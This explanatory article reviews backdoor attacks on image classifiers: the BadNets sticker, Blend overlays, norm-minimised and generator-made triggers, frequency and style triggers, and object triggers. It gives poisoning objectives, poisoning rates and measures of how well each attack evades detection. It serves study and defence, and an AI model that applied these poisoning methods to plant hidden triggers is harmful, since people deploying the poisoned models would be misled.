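# Small and natural-looking triggers in backdoor attacks: how attackers try to avoid detection, and how far it works

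## Backdoor attacks and the points at which they can be caught

In a backdoor attack, someone trains or alters a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives a wrong answer the attacker has chosen whenever an input carries a secret mark, called the trigger. The first two such attacks date from 2017, and both targeted image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to include it in the test images.

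### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, relabelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on both originals and copies. The network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

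In this case, the relabelled copies are the poisoned data, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the backdoored model gives to triggered inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, here 90.3%. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 89.3%. Gu and colleagues aimed this attack only at stop signs, but later papers mostly study a version in which the trigger makes the model assign images of every class to the target class.

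Papers differ slightly in how they calculate the attack success rate. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes images that already belong to the target class, so on a test set with ten equal classes a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. The choice makes little difference when the rate is near 100%.

Average accuracy can also hide a larger drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues used a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell by only about three points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked the accuracy of each class might have become suspicious.

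Training a backdoored model needs no special machinery. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, write it as ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Split into its two parts, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_s}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction departs from the label. $D_c$ holds the clean images $x$ with their labels $y$, $D_s$ holds the images the attacker has picked to poison, $T$ adds the trigger, and $t$ is the target class. The first sum keeps benign accuracy high, and the second installs the backdoor. The network learns the trigger in the same way as other features that predict class $t$, but the trigger is unusually reliable.

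Gu and colleagues found where their road-sign networks had stored that feature. In the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for patterns), three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in the layer.

### A faint overlay

The second attack of 2017 replaced the sticker with something much harder to notice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a second picture faintly into the whole of the first:

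$$T(x)=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)\,x$$

where $k$ is the overlay and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it shows. Later papers call this attack Blend. Chen and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting a trigger that people overlook: nobody removes the poisoned images, and outsiders who do not know the trigger cannot use the backdoor themselves.

They tested the attack on a face-recognition network trained to tell 1,283 people apart, using a dataset of around 600,000 images. They added 115 poisoned images, with random noise as the overlay and $\alpha$ at 0.2. Accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, against 97.83% without poisoning. The attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the strength of the overlay when the attacker later used it. It was 97.43% at $\alpha=0.5$, 53.74% at 0.2 and 1.83% at 0.1. The overlay could therefore be faint in the training set, where a curator might look, but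 had to be much stronger at the moment of use to work reliably. At 0.2, a Hello Kitty overlay was visible as a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice.

Chen and colleagues drew the same number of images for each person in every pass through the data, so the effect of the 115 poisoned images depended on their share of the target person's images. The average person in the dataset had around 470 images, and 115 poisoned ones added to those would make up about a fifth of the total. The attack therefore needed heavier poisoning than the figure of 115 images in 600,000, about 0.02%, suggests.

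Both attacks are still used as standard baselines, usually in a simple form. Xu and colleagues, for example, use a 3×3-pixel patch for BadNets and an overlay at $\alpha=0.2$ for Blend. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues reran both attacks on ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026). The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and on Imagenette, which has larger photographs.

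| Model | Poisoning rate | Benign accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Benign accuracy, Imagenette | ASR, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 94.7% | n/a | 87.7% | n/a |
| BadNets | 5% | 94.5% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 94.7% | 100% | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Blend | 5% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 88.6% | 98.9% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 88.6% | 73.5% |

A poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10 is 150 of the 50,000 images. Benign accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor in any row, and on Imagenette the backdoored models even scored slightly higher than the clean one. The low rate reduces the attack's success on the larger photographs, more for the faint overlay than for the patch.

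### What the attacker controls

The attacker in *BadNets* supplies a trained model in one of two ways. In the first, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends its design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they are accurate enough on a private validation set. The trainer can poison the data, change the training settings or edit the weights directly. In the second, the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it. Gu and colleagues tested the second case by taking a backdoored network trained on American road signs and retraining its final layers on Swedish ones. The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. The trigger made a difference of only 2.5 points for a network without a backdoor, so part of the backdoor had survived retraining.

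Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only add some images to the training set and doesn't know the network's design or the rest of the data. An insider on a data-collection team could carry out this attack.

Every claim about evasion depends on whether the attacker supplies the trained model or only poisons the training data. A supplier can add a term to the loss that makes the network's internal response to triggered images more like its response to clean ones, and Xu and colleagues list several attacks that do so. An attacker who only poisons data cannot change the loss and controls only the choice of images and labels. A user who receives a trained model also has no training set to inspect.

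Attackers also differ in whether they change the labels of the images they poison. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned image gets a false label, like the stop sign labeled "speed limit", and anyone who compares the image with its label can spot the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. The objective above also covers this case, with $D_s$ drawn entirely from class $t$.

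A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an ordinary network misclassifies it. An attacker using adversarial examples looks for a weakness the model already has and leaves the model unchanged, while a backdoor attacker creates the weakness during training and can therefore choose almost any trigger. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if networks were no longer vulnerable to adversarial examples, because networks are meant to be able to recognise a property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently.

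### Where a poisoned image can come to grief

A backdoor is worth nothing to the attacker unless the owner of the training set accepts the poisoned data, somebody deploys the resulting model, and the triggered input gets through at the end. Each step gives defenders an opening. Take a single photograph of a stop sign with the yellow square on it, filed under "speed limit". These are the people and methods that could catch it, or the backdoor it helps to create, roughly in the order in which they get the chance:

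- A person who sorts the training images can notice the odd square, or the wrong label.
- A sample filter scores every training image automatically, from its pixels or from the activations (internal signals) that it produces in a network, and discards those that stand apart.
- A defence during training changes the procedure so that the backdoor does not take hold, for instance by singling out images whose loss falls unusually fast.
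- Trigger inversion searches the finished model by optimisation for an input change that sends all images to one class.
- An activation detector checks whether some inputs produce internal activations that separate from those of normal images.
- Pruning removes the neurons that appear to serve the backdoor, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights with further training, usually on clean images; many versions of both work without knowledge of the trigger.
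- An input filter at run time checks each image that reaches the deployed model, and could stop the real sign with the real Post-it note.

Once training ends, the photograph itself no longer matters. Only its effect on the weights remains, until someone presents the trigger again.

Few defenders can use the whole list. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer deciding whether to build a third party's model into a safety-critical system. The developer has a handful of clean images but no training set, and so cannot use sample filters. A run-time filter comes too late for the decision. If the model arrives as a sealed program, the developer also cannot use methods that need its weights. Research has nonetheless gone mostly to the later stages. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences apply after training and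 33% during it. Few defences apply only before training or combine stages.

Chen and colleagues tried three early checks against their own attacks, and none stopped them. Counting the images under each label did not reveal the poisoning, because the counts were already very uneven beforehand. Another check computed the average training image and discarded the 5% of images farthest from it. This removed none of the poisoned images in either attack they tried, one of which used a faint overlay of a pair of glasses. The test was weak because faces and lighting vary between photographs far more than a faint overlay changes any one of them.

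The third check started from a network in which every layer but the last had learned only from clean data. With this precaution, the Hello Kitty overlay needed many more poisoned images than before (1,154 for an ASR of 92.70%), but the noise overlay needed fewer (11 for an ASR of 99.86%).

The checks in the list use different kinds of evidence, which Tajalli and colleagues sort by location. They define a footprint as a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour in one of three spaces. Input space is the image itself, and the footprint there is the difference between a picture with the trigger and the same picture without it. Feature space is the network's internal activations, typically in its next-to-last layer, where triggered images may form their own cluster. Parameter space is the network's weights, where the backdoor may be located in a few neurons or channels that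 respond strongly to the trigger or have an unusually large influence on the output. The dedicated neurons in the road-sign networks are a parameter-space footprint.

A person inspecting photographs looks for signs of a backdoor in input space, activation detectors look for them in feature space, and pruning and fine-tuning change the model in parameter space. Early versions of trigger inversion worked in input space, and later ones in feature space.

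Attackers have two main ways to make a trigger less conspicuous. One is to shrink the change it makes to the image until neither a person nor a pixel comparison can detect it. The other is to build the trigger from features that ordinary images already contain, such as sunglasses on a face, so that it looks unremarkable. Both tactics start with the image, but many of the checks listed above examine activations or weights. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks and found that those that were hard to detect in one space were often easy to detect in another, so a trigger that gets past one check may still be caught by a different one.

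## Making the trigger small: L_p norms and what shrinking costs

A claim that a trigger is small depends on how its size is measured. Take an image $x$ made of $n$ values, three per pixel in a colour picture (red, green and blue), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The trigger changes the image by $\delta=T(x)-x$, a list of $n$ differences, many of which may be zero. An L_p norm turns that list into a single number, and papers on backdoors use four of them:

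$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq0\}\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

L0 counts the values that changed, regardless of how much they changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is straight-line distance, which gives large changes extra weight because it squares each change. L-infinity is the size of the largest single change.

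### The same trigger can be large or small

A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose one attacker uses a 3×3 patch that changes 27 of those values by 0.8 each. Another uses a faint pattern that changes every value by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

| Trigger | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
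| 3×3 patch | 27 | 21.6 | 4.16 | 0.8 |
| Faint pattern | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

Whether a trigger counts as small depends on the norm. The patch is smaller under L0 and L1, and the pattern is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. A change of size $c$ to $k$ values has an L1 norm of $kc$, an L2 norm of $c\sqrt{k}$ and an L-infinity norm of $c$. Spreading the same total change over four times as many values therefore halves the L2 norm, quarters the L-infinity norm, quadruples L0 and leaves L1 unchanged.

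Real attacks show the same reversal. Tajalli and colleagues measured the triggers below on Imagenette. WaNet bends the image slightly, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. The last two columns, SSIM and LPIPS, are perceptual measures explained below. A higher SSIM or a lower LPIPS means two images are more alike.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
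| BadNets | 73.3 | 6.94 | 0.879 | 0.981 | 0.0152 |
| Blend | 1,620 | 13.8 | 0.198 | 0.697 | 0.203 |
| WaNet | 225 | 2.94 | 0.190 | 0.981 | 0.0140 |
| BppAttack | 151 | 1.30 | 0.0196 | 0.983 | 0.0019 |

The BadNets patch has about half the L1 norm of BppAttack, but five times its L2 norm and 45 times its L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10, BadNets again has the lower L1 norm (13.2 against 24.6) and the higher L2 norm (2.84 against 0.525).

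Norms are also hard to compare between datasets because larger images have more values to add up. BppAttack's L2 norm is 2.5 times as large on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10, although the average squared change per value is almost the same.

A trigger's measured size also depends on which images the researcher measures. Some attackers use a weak trigger in the training data and a strong one to activate the backdoor, as Chen and colleagues did with their overlays in 2017. In Adap-Blend, a later attack of this kind, the trigger has an L2 norm of 7.35 on Imagenette's poisoned training images and 13.9 on the images that activate the backdoor. The lower figure is a poor guide to what someone checking incoming images would see.

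### Measures closer to human sight

An L_p norm depends only on an image's pixel values, not on how they are arranged. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) wanted triggers that would get past a human inspector, so in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* they added two measures meant to track human judgement.

One builds on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which divides both images into small blocks and compares each pair of blocks on brightness, contrast and structure:

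$$\frac{c_1+2m_am_b}{c_1+m_a^2+m_b^2}\qquad \frac{c_2+2s_as_b}{c_2+s_a^2+s_b^2}\qquad \frac{c_3+s_{ab}}{c_3+s_as_b}$$

For two blocks $a$ and $b$, $m$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $s_{ab}$ the covariance, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ prevent division by zero. Each fraction equals 1 when the blocks are identical. SSIM multiplies the three fractions and averages the product over all blocks. Li and colleagues used a variant called PASS, which aligns the two images geometrically before comparing them.

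Their other measure, LPIPS, runs both images through a network trained on photographs and measures how far apart the internal activations are, so identical images score 0.

Such measures are useful because they can distinguish triggers with similar L-infinity norms. On Imagenette, Blend and WaNet have almost the same norm, but WaNet's SSIM is far higher and its LPIPS is about a fourteenth of Blend's. Blend lays a second picture over the whole image, while WaNet bends the image slightly. The bend changes pixels a lot along edges, where content has moved, but hardly at all in smooth areas, so the image keeps its structure.

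Perceptual measures can also understate how visible a trigger is. On Imagenette, the BadNets patch gets the same SSIM as WaNet and nearly the same LPIPS, probably because the scores are averaged over the image and a patch in one corner leaves most of it unchanged. People found the patch much easier to spot than WaNet in a test reported in *LIRA*. Doan, Lao and colleagues took 25 photographs of German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and asked 40 people who had already learned how each attack worked to say which images were genuine. They were wrong on 7.4% of images in the patch test, 5.7% in the Blend test and 28.0% in the WaNet test, where some noticed that round signs were no longer quite round. For LIRA, the team's own attack, the error rate was 50.4%, about what guessing would give.

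### How attackers shrink a trigger

The simplest way to shrink a trigger is to lower its contrast. A BadNets patch replaces the pixels underneath it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) instead kept the original pixels and made them slightly lighter where the pattern was white and slightly darker where it was black. They tried changes of 16, 32 and 64 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At 16, a sparse 3×3 pattern is also faint, with an L2 norm of at most 0.33, against 4.16 for the bold patch in the example above.

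In their clean-label attack, Turner and colleagues also distorted each poisoned image before adding the trigger, so that the image would be hard to classify without it. They allowed this distortion an L2 norm of up to 300 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 1.18 on the 0 to 1 scale. The trigger's norm therefore does not measure most of the change an attacker may make to a training image.

#### Penalising size during the search

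Li and colleagues let an optimiser design the trigger. It starts from random noise $\delta_0$ and looks for a pattern that strongly excites a neuron linked to the target class while keeping the norm low:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda_1\,\big\|A(\delta)-c\,A(\delta_0)\big\|_2+\lambda_2\,\|\delta\|_p$$

$A(\delta)$ is the neuron's activation when the network receives the pattern alone, and $c$ sets how much stronger than its starting value that activation should become. The $\lambda$ weights balance the two terms, which conflict because a stronger activation usually needs a larger pattern. The attacker chooses the norm at which to stop. The attacker needs a trained network to optimise the pattern against, and then retrains that network on poisoned data.

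The choice of norm determines what the trigger looks like. Minimising the L2 norm produces faint noise across the image. For L0, Li and colleagues repeatedly froze the pixel that contributed least, until only a few strong pixels could still change. The L-infinity penalty acts only on the largest value at any moment, which made the search swing back and forth, so they instead penalised every value above a ceiling and gradually lowered the ceiling. The paper's L-infinity figures don't appear to share one scale, which makes them hard to compare with other work.

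The same team also hid text in the images. An image file stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and overwriting the last digit changes the value by at most 1/255. A 500-character text takes 4,000 digits, more than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the rest goes into the second-to-last digits, which raises the largest possible change to 3/255.

#### Training a network to make the trigger

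LIRA replaces the fixed pattern with a second neural network, $g$, that produces different noise for every image:

$$T(x)=x+g(x),\qquad \|g(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Doan and colleagues set the limit $\epsilon$ to 0.005. They alternated between training the generator and the classifier, so that the generator learned to produce noise that suited the classifier and the classifier learned to respond to it. They then froze the generator and trained the classifier further. The attacker here controls the whole training process.

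The ASR rounded to 100% on all four datasets, with no significant difference when the team varied $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so saving the image would erase a change of 0.001, while a one-step change can survive at $\epsilon = 0.005$. A trigger of 0.001 would work only if the attacker could feed unrounded numbers straight to the network.

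#### Bending the image or coarsening its colours

WaNet and BppAttack use an image operation as the trigger instead of adding a pattern. WaNet applies a small, smooth warp that shifts parts of the picture by slightly different amounts. BppAttack rounds colours to a coarser set of levels, and on Imagenette this changed no value by more than 0.0196, or five brightness steps. In both cases the exact change depends on the image, so nobody could cut the trigger out of one picture and paste it into another.

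#### Hiding the change in broad gradients

Each colour channel of an image can also be written as a sum of waves, using the discrete cosine transform. Low-frequency waves describe broad changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues altered only three low-frequency waves per channel. This changes nine numbers in total, but the effect spreads thinly over the whole picture. The transform preserves the L2 norm, so the L2 norm of those nine changes equals the L2 norm of the trigger in pixels.

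Because the attacker in this case only poisons data and cannot see the victim's network, Liu and colleagues used an evolutionary search. It keeps a set of candidate triggers, recombines and mutates them, and tests each on a substitute network. The search scores each candidate on how well the substitute learns the backdoor while still classifying clean images correctly, on the trigger's L2 norm, and on how close its waves are to the lowest frequency. It favours candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every score.

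On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned and relabelled, the resulting trigger had an L2 norm of 0.318 and an ASR of 99.99%. Liu and colleagues measured norms of 2.74 for a BadNets patch and 0.485 for FTrojan, an earlier attack that also alters frequencies. They did not test BppAttack, but Tajalli and colleagues measured its norm at 0.525, which would put it close to FTrojan.

One part of the LADDER comparison looks unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that on a set of face images WaNet had a lower L2 norm than FTrojan but a much worse peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), and they conclude that PSNR tracks the trigger poorly. But PSNR is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale, $10\log_{10}(n/\|\delta\|_2^2)$. For images of one size, a trigger with a lower L2 norm must have a better PSNR, and averaging over many images cannot explain a gap as large as the one reported. The WaNet figures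 probably contain an error. The paper's SSIM results are a better example of a measure missing small differences. FIBA, another frequency attack, has nearly six times LADDER's L2 norm on CIFAR-10, but its SSIM is only about 1% lower.

### Why a faint trigger is harder to learn

A simplified model shows why smaller triggers are harder for a network to recognise. Suppose the network detects the trigger $\delta$ with a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1. Adding the trigger raises the sum by $w\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\|\delta\|_2$. Across clean images, the sum varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the trigger raises it by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ standard deviations. Halving the trigger's strength halves this limit. Real networks are not linear and can do better than this. The direction of $\delta$ also matters, so an optimised trigger can outperform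 random noise of equal norm. Still, the experiments mostly agree with the model.

The hidden text allows a clean test of trigger size because its length sets the size of the change. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that a network needed 300 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn a 200-character text, but only 11 to learn a 600-character one. The shorter text, which has an L2 norm of at most 0.16, also had a lower ASR.

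Very sparse triggers have the same problem. On handwritten digits, a single-pixel BadNets trigger needed 80 epochs and a poisoning rate of 50% within the source class, while a four-pixel pattern needed five epochs and 10%. Both ended with an ASR above 99%. Among the optimised triggers, though, the network learned a few strong pixels faster than faint noise across the image, taking a few epochs to pass 90% with the pixels and more than ten with the noise.

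How small a trigger can get also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), every L2 trigger that Li and colleagues tried had an ASR above 90%. On German traffic signs, the ASR passed 80% only when the L2 norm was above 9, near the top of the range they tested.

Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off between a trigger's size and the attack's success. They optimised a trigger for two goals, a low training loss and a low L2 norm, and varied the weight on each. As they put more weight on the norm, the trigger shrank and the attack failed more often. Most of the change happened within a narrow range of weights, where repeated runs also gave very different results. An attacker who tunes the balance by hand may therefore end up with a trigger that people can see or one that doesn't work.

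#### More poisoned data

Poisoning more images can make up for a faint trigger. In Turner and colleagues' experiments on the "dog" class of CIFAR-10, the low-contrast triggers failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300 or more. With 300 images, the ASR rose as the contrast increased from 16 to 64, then stayed about the same up to full contrast. However, each added image gives a curator or filter another chance to notice something.

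In Tajalli and colleagues' results, shrinking the trigger weakens the attack more in some cases than in others. The table gives the ASR at two poisoning rates on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 5% | CIFAR-100, 0.3% | Tiny-ImageNet, 5% | Tiny-ImageNet, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 88.6% | 99.4% | 84.2% |
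| WaNet | 99.8% | 91.7% | 99.9% | 87.9% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 4.7% |

The bold patch loses the least on every dataset. BppAttack, which has the lowest L2 norm of the four, does about as well as Blend on CIFAR-100 but collapses on Tiny-ImageNet. On Imagenette, BppAttack reached only 73.6% at the higher rate and 1.0% at the lower one, while WaNet fell from 97.2% to 61.0%. Blend has a far larger L2 norm than WaNet but loses slightly more on both datasets in the table, so the norm alone does not predict how well a network will learn a trigger.

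WaNet also reduced benign accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.3% to 66.8%, while the other three attacks reduced it by less than one percentage point at the same poisoning rate. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect might notice WaNet's drop.

The network's design affects how well a trigger works as well. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues also attacked a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. BadNets reached 100% attack success and Blend 99.0%, but WaNet reached only 22.1% and BppAttack 3.5%. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, WaNet reached 99.4% and BppAttack 59.5%. The transformer classified only 80.6% of clean images correctly, so better training might change the result. An attacker who only poisons data usually cannot choose the victim's architecture, so a subtle trigger is riskier for them than a patch.

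#### Ways around the cost

Attackers who control training can avoid most of these losses. LIRA's success hardly depended on the size limit, because its generator and classifier were trained together. Doan and colleagues describe WaNet, too, as an attack by someone with full access to the model. We can infer little from results in that setting about what an attacker who only contributes poisoned images could achieve.

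A contributor can still use a faint trigger for training and a bold one later. Turner and colleagues trained networks with the faintest version of their pattern and tested them with the full-contrast version. Wherever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the bold one raised it to nearly 100%. This helps the training images pass inspection, but anyone who looks at the later input can see the pattern.

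### What cropping and compression remove

Data augmentation can damage a trigger that a network could otherwise learn. Most training pipelines use it, randomly flipping and cropping images to add variety. When Turner and colleagues applied flips and small crops to CIFAR-10, their trigger in one corner became almost useless. Copying the pattern into all four corners solved the problem, and augmentation then made the attack more successful than before. Using four copies quadruples the number of changed values and doubles the L2 norm.

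After training, the image that should activate the backdoor may be compressed, resized or filtered. JPEG compression saves space largely by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and many faint triggers consist of such detail. Jiang, Li and colleagues argue in *Color Backdoor* that attackers who pursue visual stealth can lose robustness to this kind of processing. They tested a range of triggers on CIFAR-10. In the table, "shrink and pad" means making the image two pixels smaller and filling the gap with black, and the JPEG quality was 75%.

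| Trigger | ASR, unprocessed | ASR, shrink and pad | ASR, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blend | 96.03% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| WaNet | 96.14% | 57.13% | 13.05% |
| Li and colleagues, L0 | 77.63% | 43.30% | 35.06% |
| Li and colleagues, L2 | 99.86% | 12.21% | 9.23% |
| Colour shift | 97.55% | 93.61% | 96.89% |

The faint L2 noise went from nearly perfect to useless. The few strong pixels of the L0 trigger started lower but held up better.

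The last row shows Jiang and colleagues' own attack, which shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. They limited the shift so that the pictures still looked natural, and JPEG compression barely weakened the trigger. This complicates their claim, because the trigger was inconspicuous without being fragile. JPEG discards fine detail, which makes up most of a faint noise trigger but is absent from a uniform colour shift.

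LADDER provides a more controlled test of that explanation. Liu and colleagues ran the same search four times on CIFAR-10, with the trigger confined to low, middle or high frequencies or free to use the whole spectrum. All four versions had an ASR above 99% on unprocessed images. Across eight image treatments, including blurring, brightening and JPEG compression, the low-frequency trigger averaged 90.2%, while the other three averaged between 6.9% and 8.3%. (The paper prints averages of 17% to 18% for those three, apparently because it includes the unprocessed images in their averages but not in the low-frequency trigger's.) At a JPEG quality of 90%, a mild setting, the low-frequency version kept 89.9%, while the others fell to between 9% and 10%, about chance level for ten classes. A faint trigger can therefore survive compression if the attacker puts it in frequencies that compression damages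 little.

The two studies disagree sharply on patches. Liu and colleagues found that BadNets kept an ASR of 92.6% at a JPEG quality of 50%, while Jiang and colleagues found that milder compression reduced it to 41.6%. The two teams may have used different patches, and neither figure can be assumed to hold for patches in general.

The treatments also reduce accuracy on clean images. A light blur reduced the ASR of the BadNets patch to 15.1%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 66.2%. JPEG compression at 90% quality lowered clean accuracy by only one to three points for most of the models. It disabled the middle- and high-frequency triggers but left the patch and the low-frequency trigger working.

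## Triggers that are ordinary objects or effects in an image

A trigger can be large and in plain view and still escape notice if people expect to see that sort of thing in a photograph. Researchers call such triggers "natural", but they use the word loosely. For example, *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) applies it to reflections, changes of style and WaNet's warps.

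A natural-looking trigger may be a photographic effect, such as a reflection or evening light. It may also be an object that the attacker adds to the scene, such as a flower, a dog's harness or a pair of sunglasses. Or it may be an attribute that some clean images already have, such as high contrast, in which case the attacker does not need to edit the training images.

### Reflections and evening light

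A photograph taken through a window often shows a faint second scene reflected in the glass. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) describes Refool, an attack that uses such reflections as its trigger. Refool generates them from a mathematical model of how reflections form and adds them to a small part of the training set. The attack worked on five datasets across three computer vision tasks. The altered images resemble those made by Blend, but a reflection is much easier for a viewer to explain than a Hello Kitty watermark.

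The DFST attack changes the style of the whole picture. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), Cheng, Liu and colleagues trained an image generator on the ordinary training images and a set of pictures in a particular style, such as photographs taken at sunset. The generator learns to transfer that style, so a midday scene comes out looking like an evening one. The attacker then trains the classifier to assign restyled images to the target class. Because the classifier might learn only a simple cue, such as an orange tint, DFST adds a training step called controlled detoxification, which discourages reliance on simple features. Only an attacker who controls the training can add this step.

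The style is easy for a network to learn. When Tajalli and colleagues ran DFST on four datasets, its ASR was at least 99.5% on each, even with only 0.3% of the training set poisoned. Several faint triggers failed at that rate. Benign accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. But when Xu and colleagues tried nine repair methods on a CIFAR-10 network with a DFST backdoor, eight of them cut the ASR from 100% to below 23%.

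### Natural-looking does not mean small

Restyling changes almost every pixel. On CIFAR-10, DFST had the largest L2 norm of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured, at 10.8. The BadNets patch had a norm of 2.84 and WaNet's warp 1.42. DFST's L1 norm of 487, spread over 3,072 values, is an average change of 0.16 per value, or about 40 of the 255 brightness steps. The change is also large on perceptual measures. Compared with Blend, DFST had a lower SSIM (0.719 against 0.784) and an LPIPS more than three times as high.

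The patch changes the image far less than restyling does by most of these measures, but it looks like a sticker, while a well-restyled photograph still looks like a photograph. The measures don't capture this difference because they compare the triggered image with the original. A person sorting training data doesn't have the original and judges only whether the picture in front of them is plausible. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, arguing against the usual view that a stealthy trigger must be invisible.

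Only a test with human viewers can show whether people would notice DFST's trigger. Its high L2 norm doesn't show that they would, because a clumsy style transfer with smeared edges could have the same norm as a convincing one. The sunset theme isn't enough to conclude that the trigger would go unnoticed, either.

### Adding an object to the scene

To use an object as a trigger, attackers have usually had to paste it into each picture by hand or photograph it in many settings. Wang and colleagues automated this work in an attack called VSSC. A language model suggests objects that would look normal beside every class in the dataset. An image generator adds the chosen object to each picture, and another model checks that it is present and fits the scene. The attacker discards pictures that keep failing the check.

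The generator draws a new version of the object for each image, with a position, size and lighting that suit the picture. The network therefore has to learn something closer to the general idea of a red flower than to one fixed pattern.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on photographs of 15 dog breeds. They poisoned 5% of the training set and labelled those images "Maltese dog". Against a ResNet18 model, a red flower had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.65% and a harness 89.69%, compared with 99.57% for a BadNets patch. In photographs of food, nuts reached 93.91% and strawberries 91.15%. On unprocessed images, the object triggers were slightly less reliable than the patch.

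The object triggers worked much better than the patch after the triggered images were printed and photographed, which blurs them and shifts their colours. On dog pictures, the flower's ASR was 97.62%, compared with 26.19% for Blend and zero for the patch. On food pictures, nuts reached 93.33% and the patch 6.67%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, so they are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. A large object is still recognisable after losing some detail, whereas a network that has learned one exact patch may not recognise a distorted copy.

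The trigger can also be a real object. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues took 100 photographs of scenes containing real flowers, harnesses, nuts or strawberries. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR on ResNet18 was between 60% and 65%. At 30%, it rose to between 81% and 89%, but few attackers could poison that much of a training set. The drop from 95.65% for generated flowers to 65% for real ones suggests that the network had partly learned how the generator renders flowers.

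Real objects had mixed success as triggers on other tasks. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. When 10% of the detector's training images were poisoned, a real lemon in the scene made 97.89% of the boxes disappear. When the attack instead aimed to have every object labelled "aeroplane", the lemon worked for 69.72% of objects.

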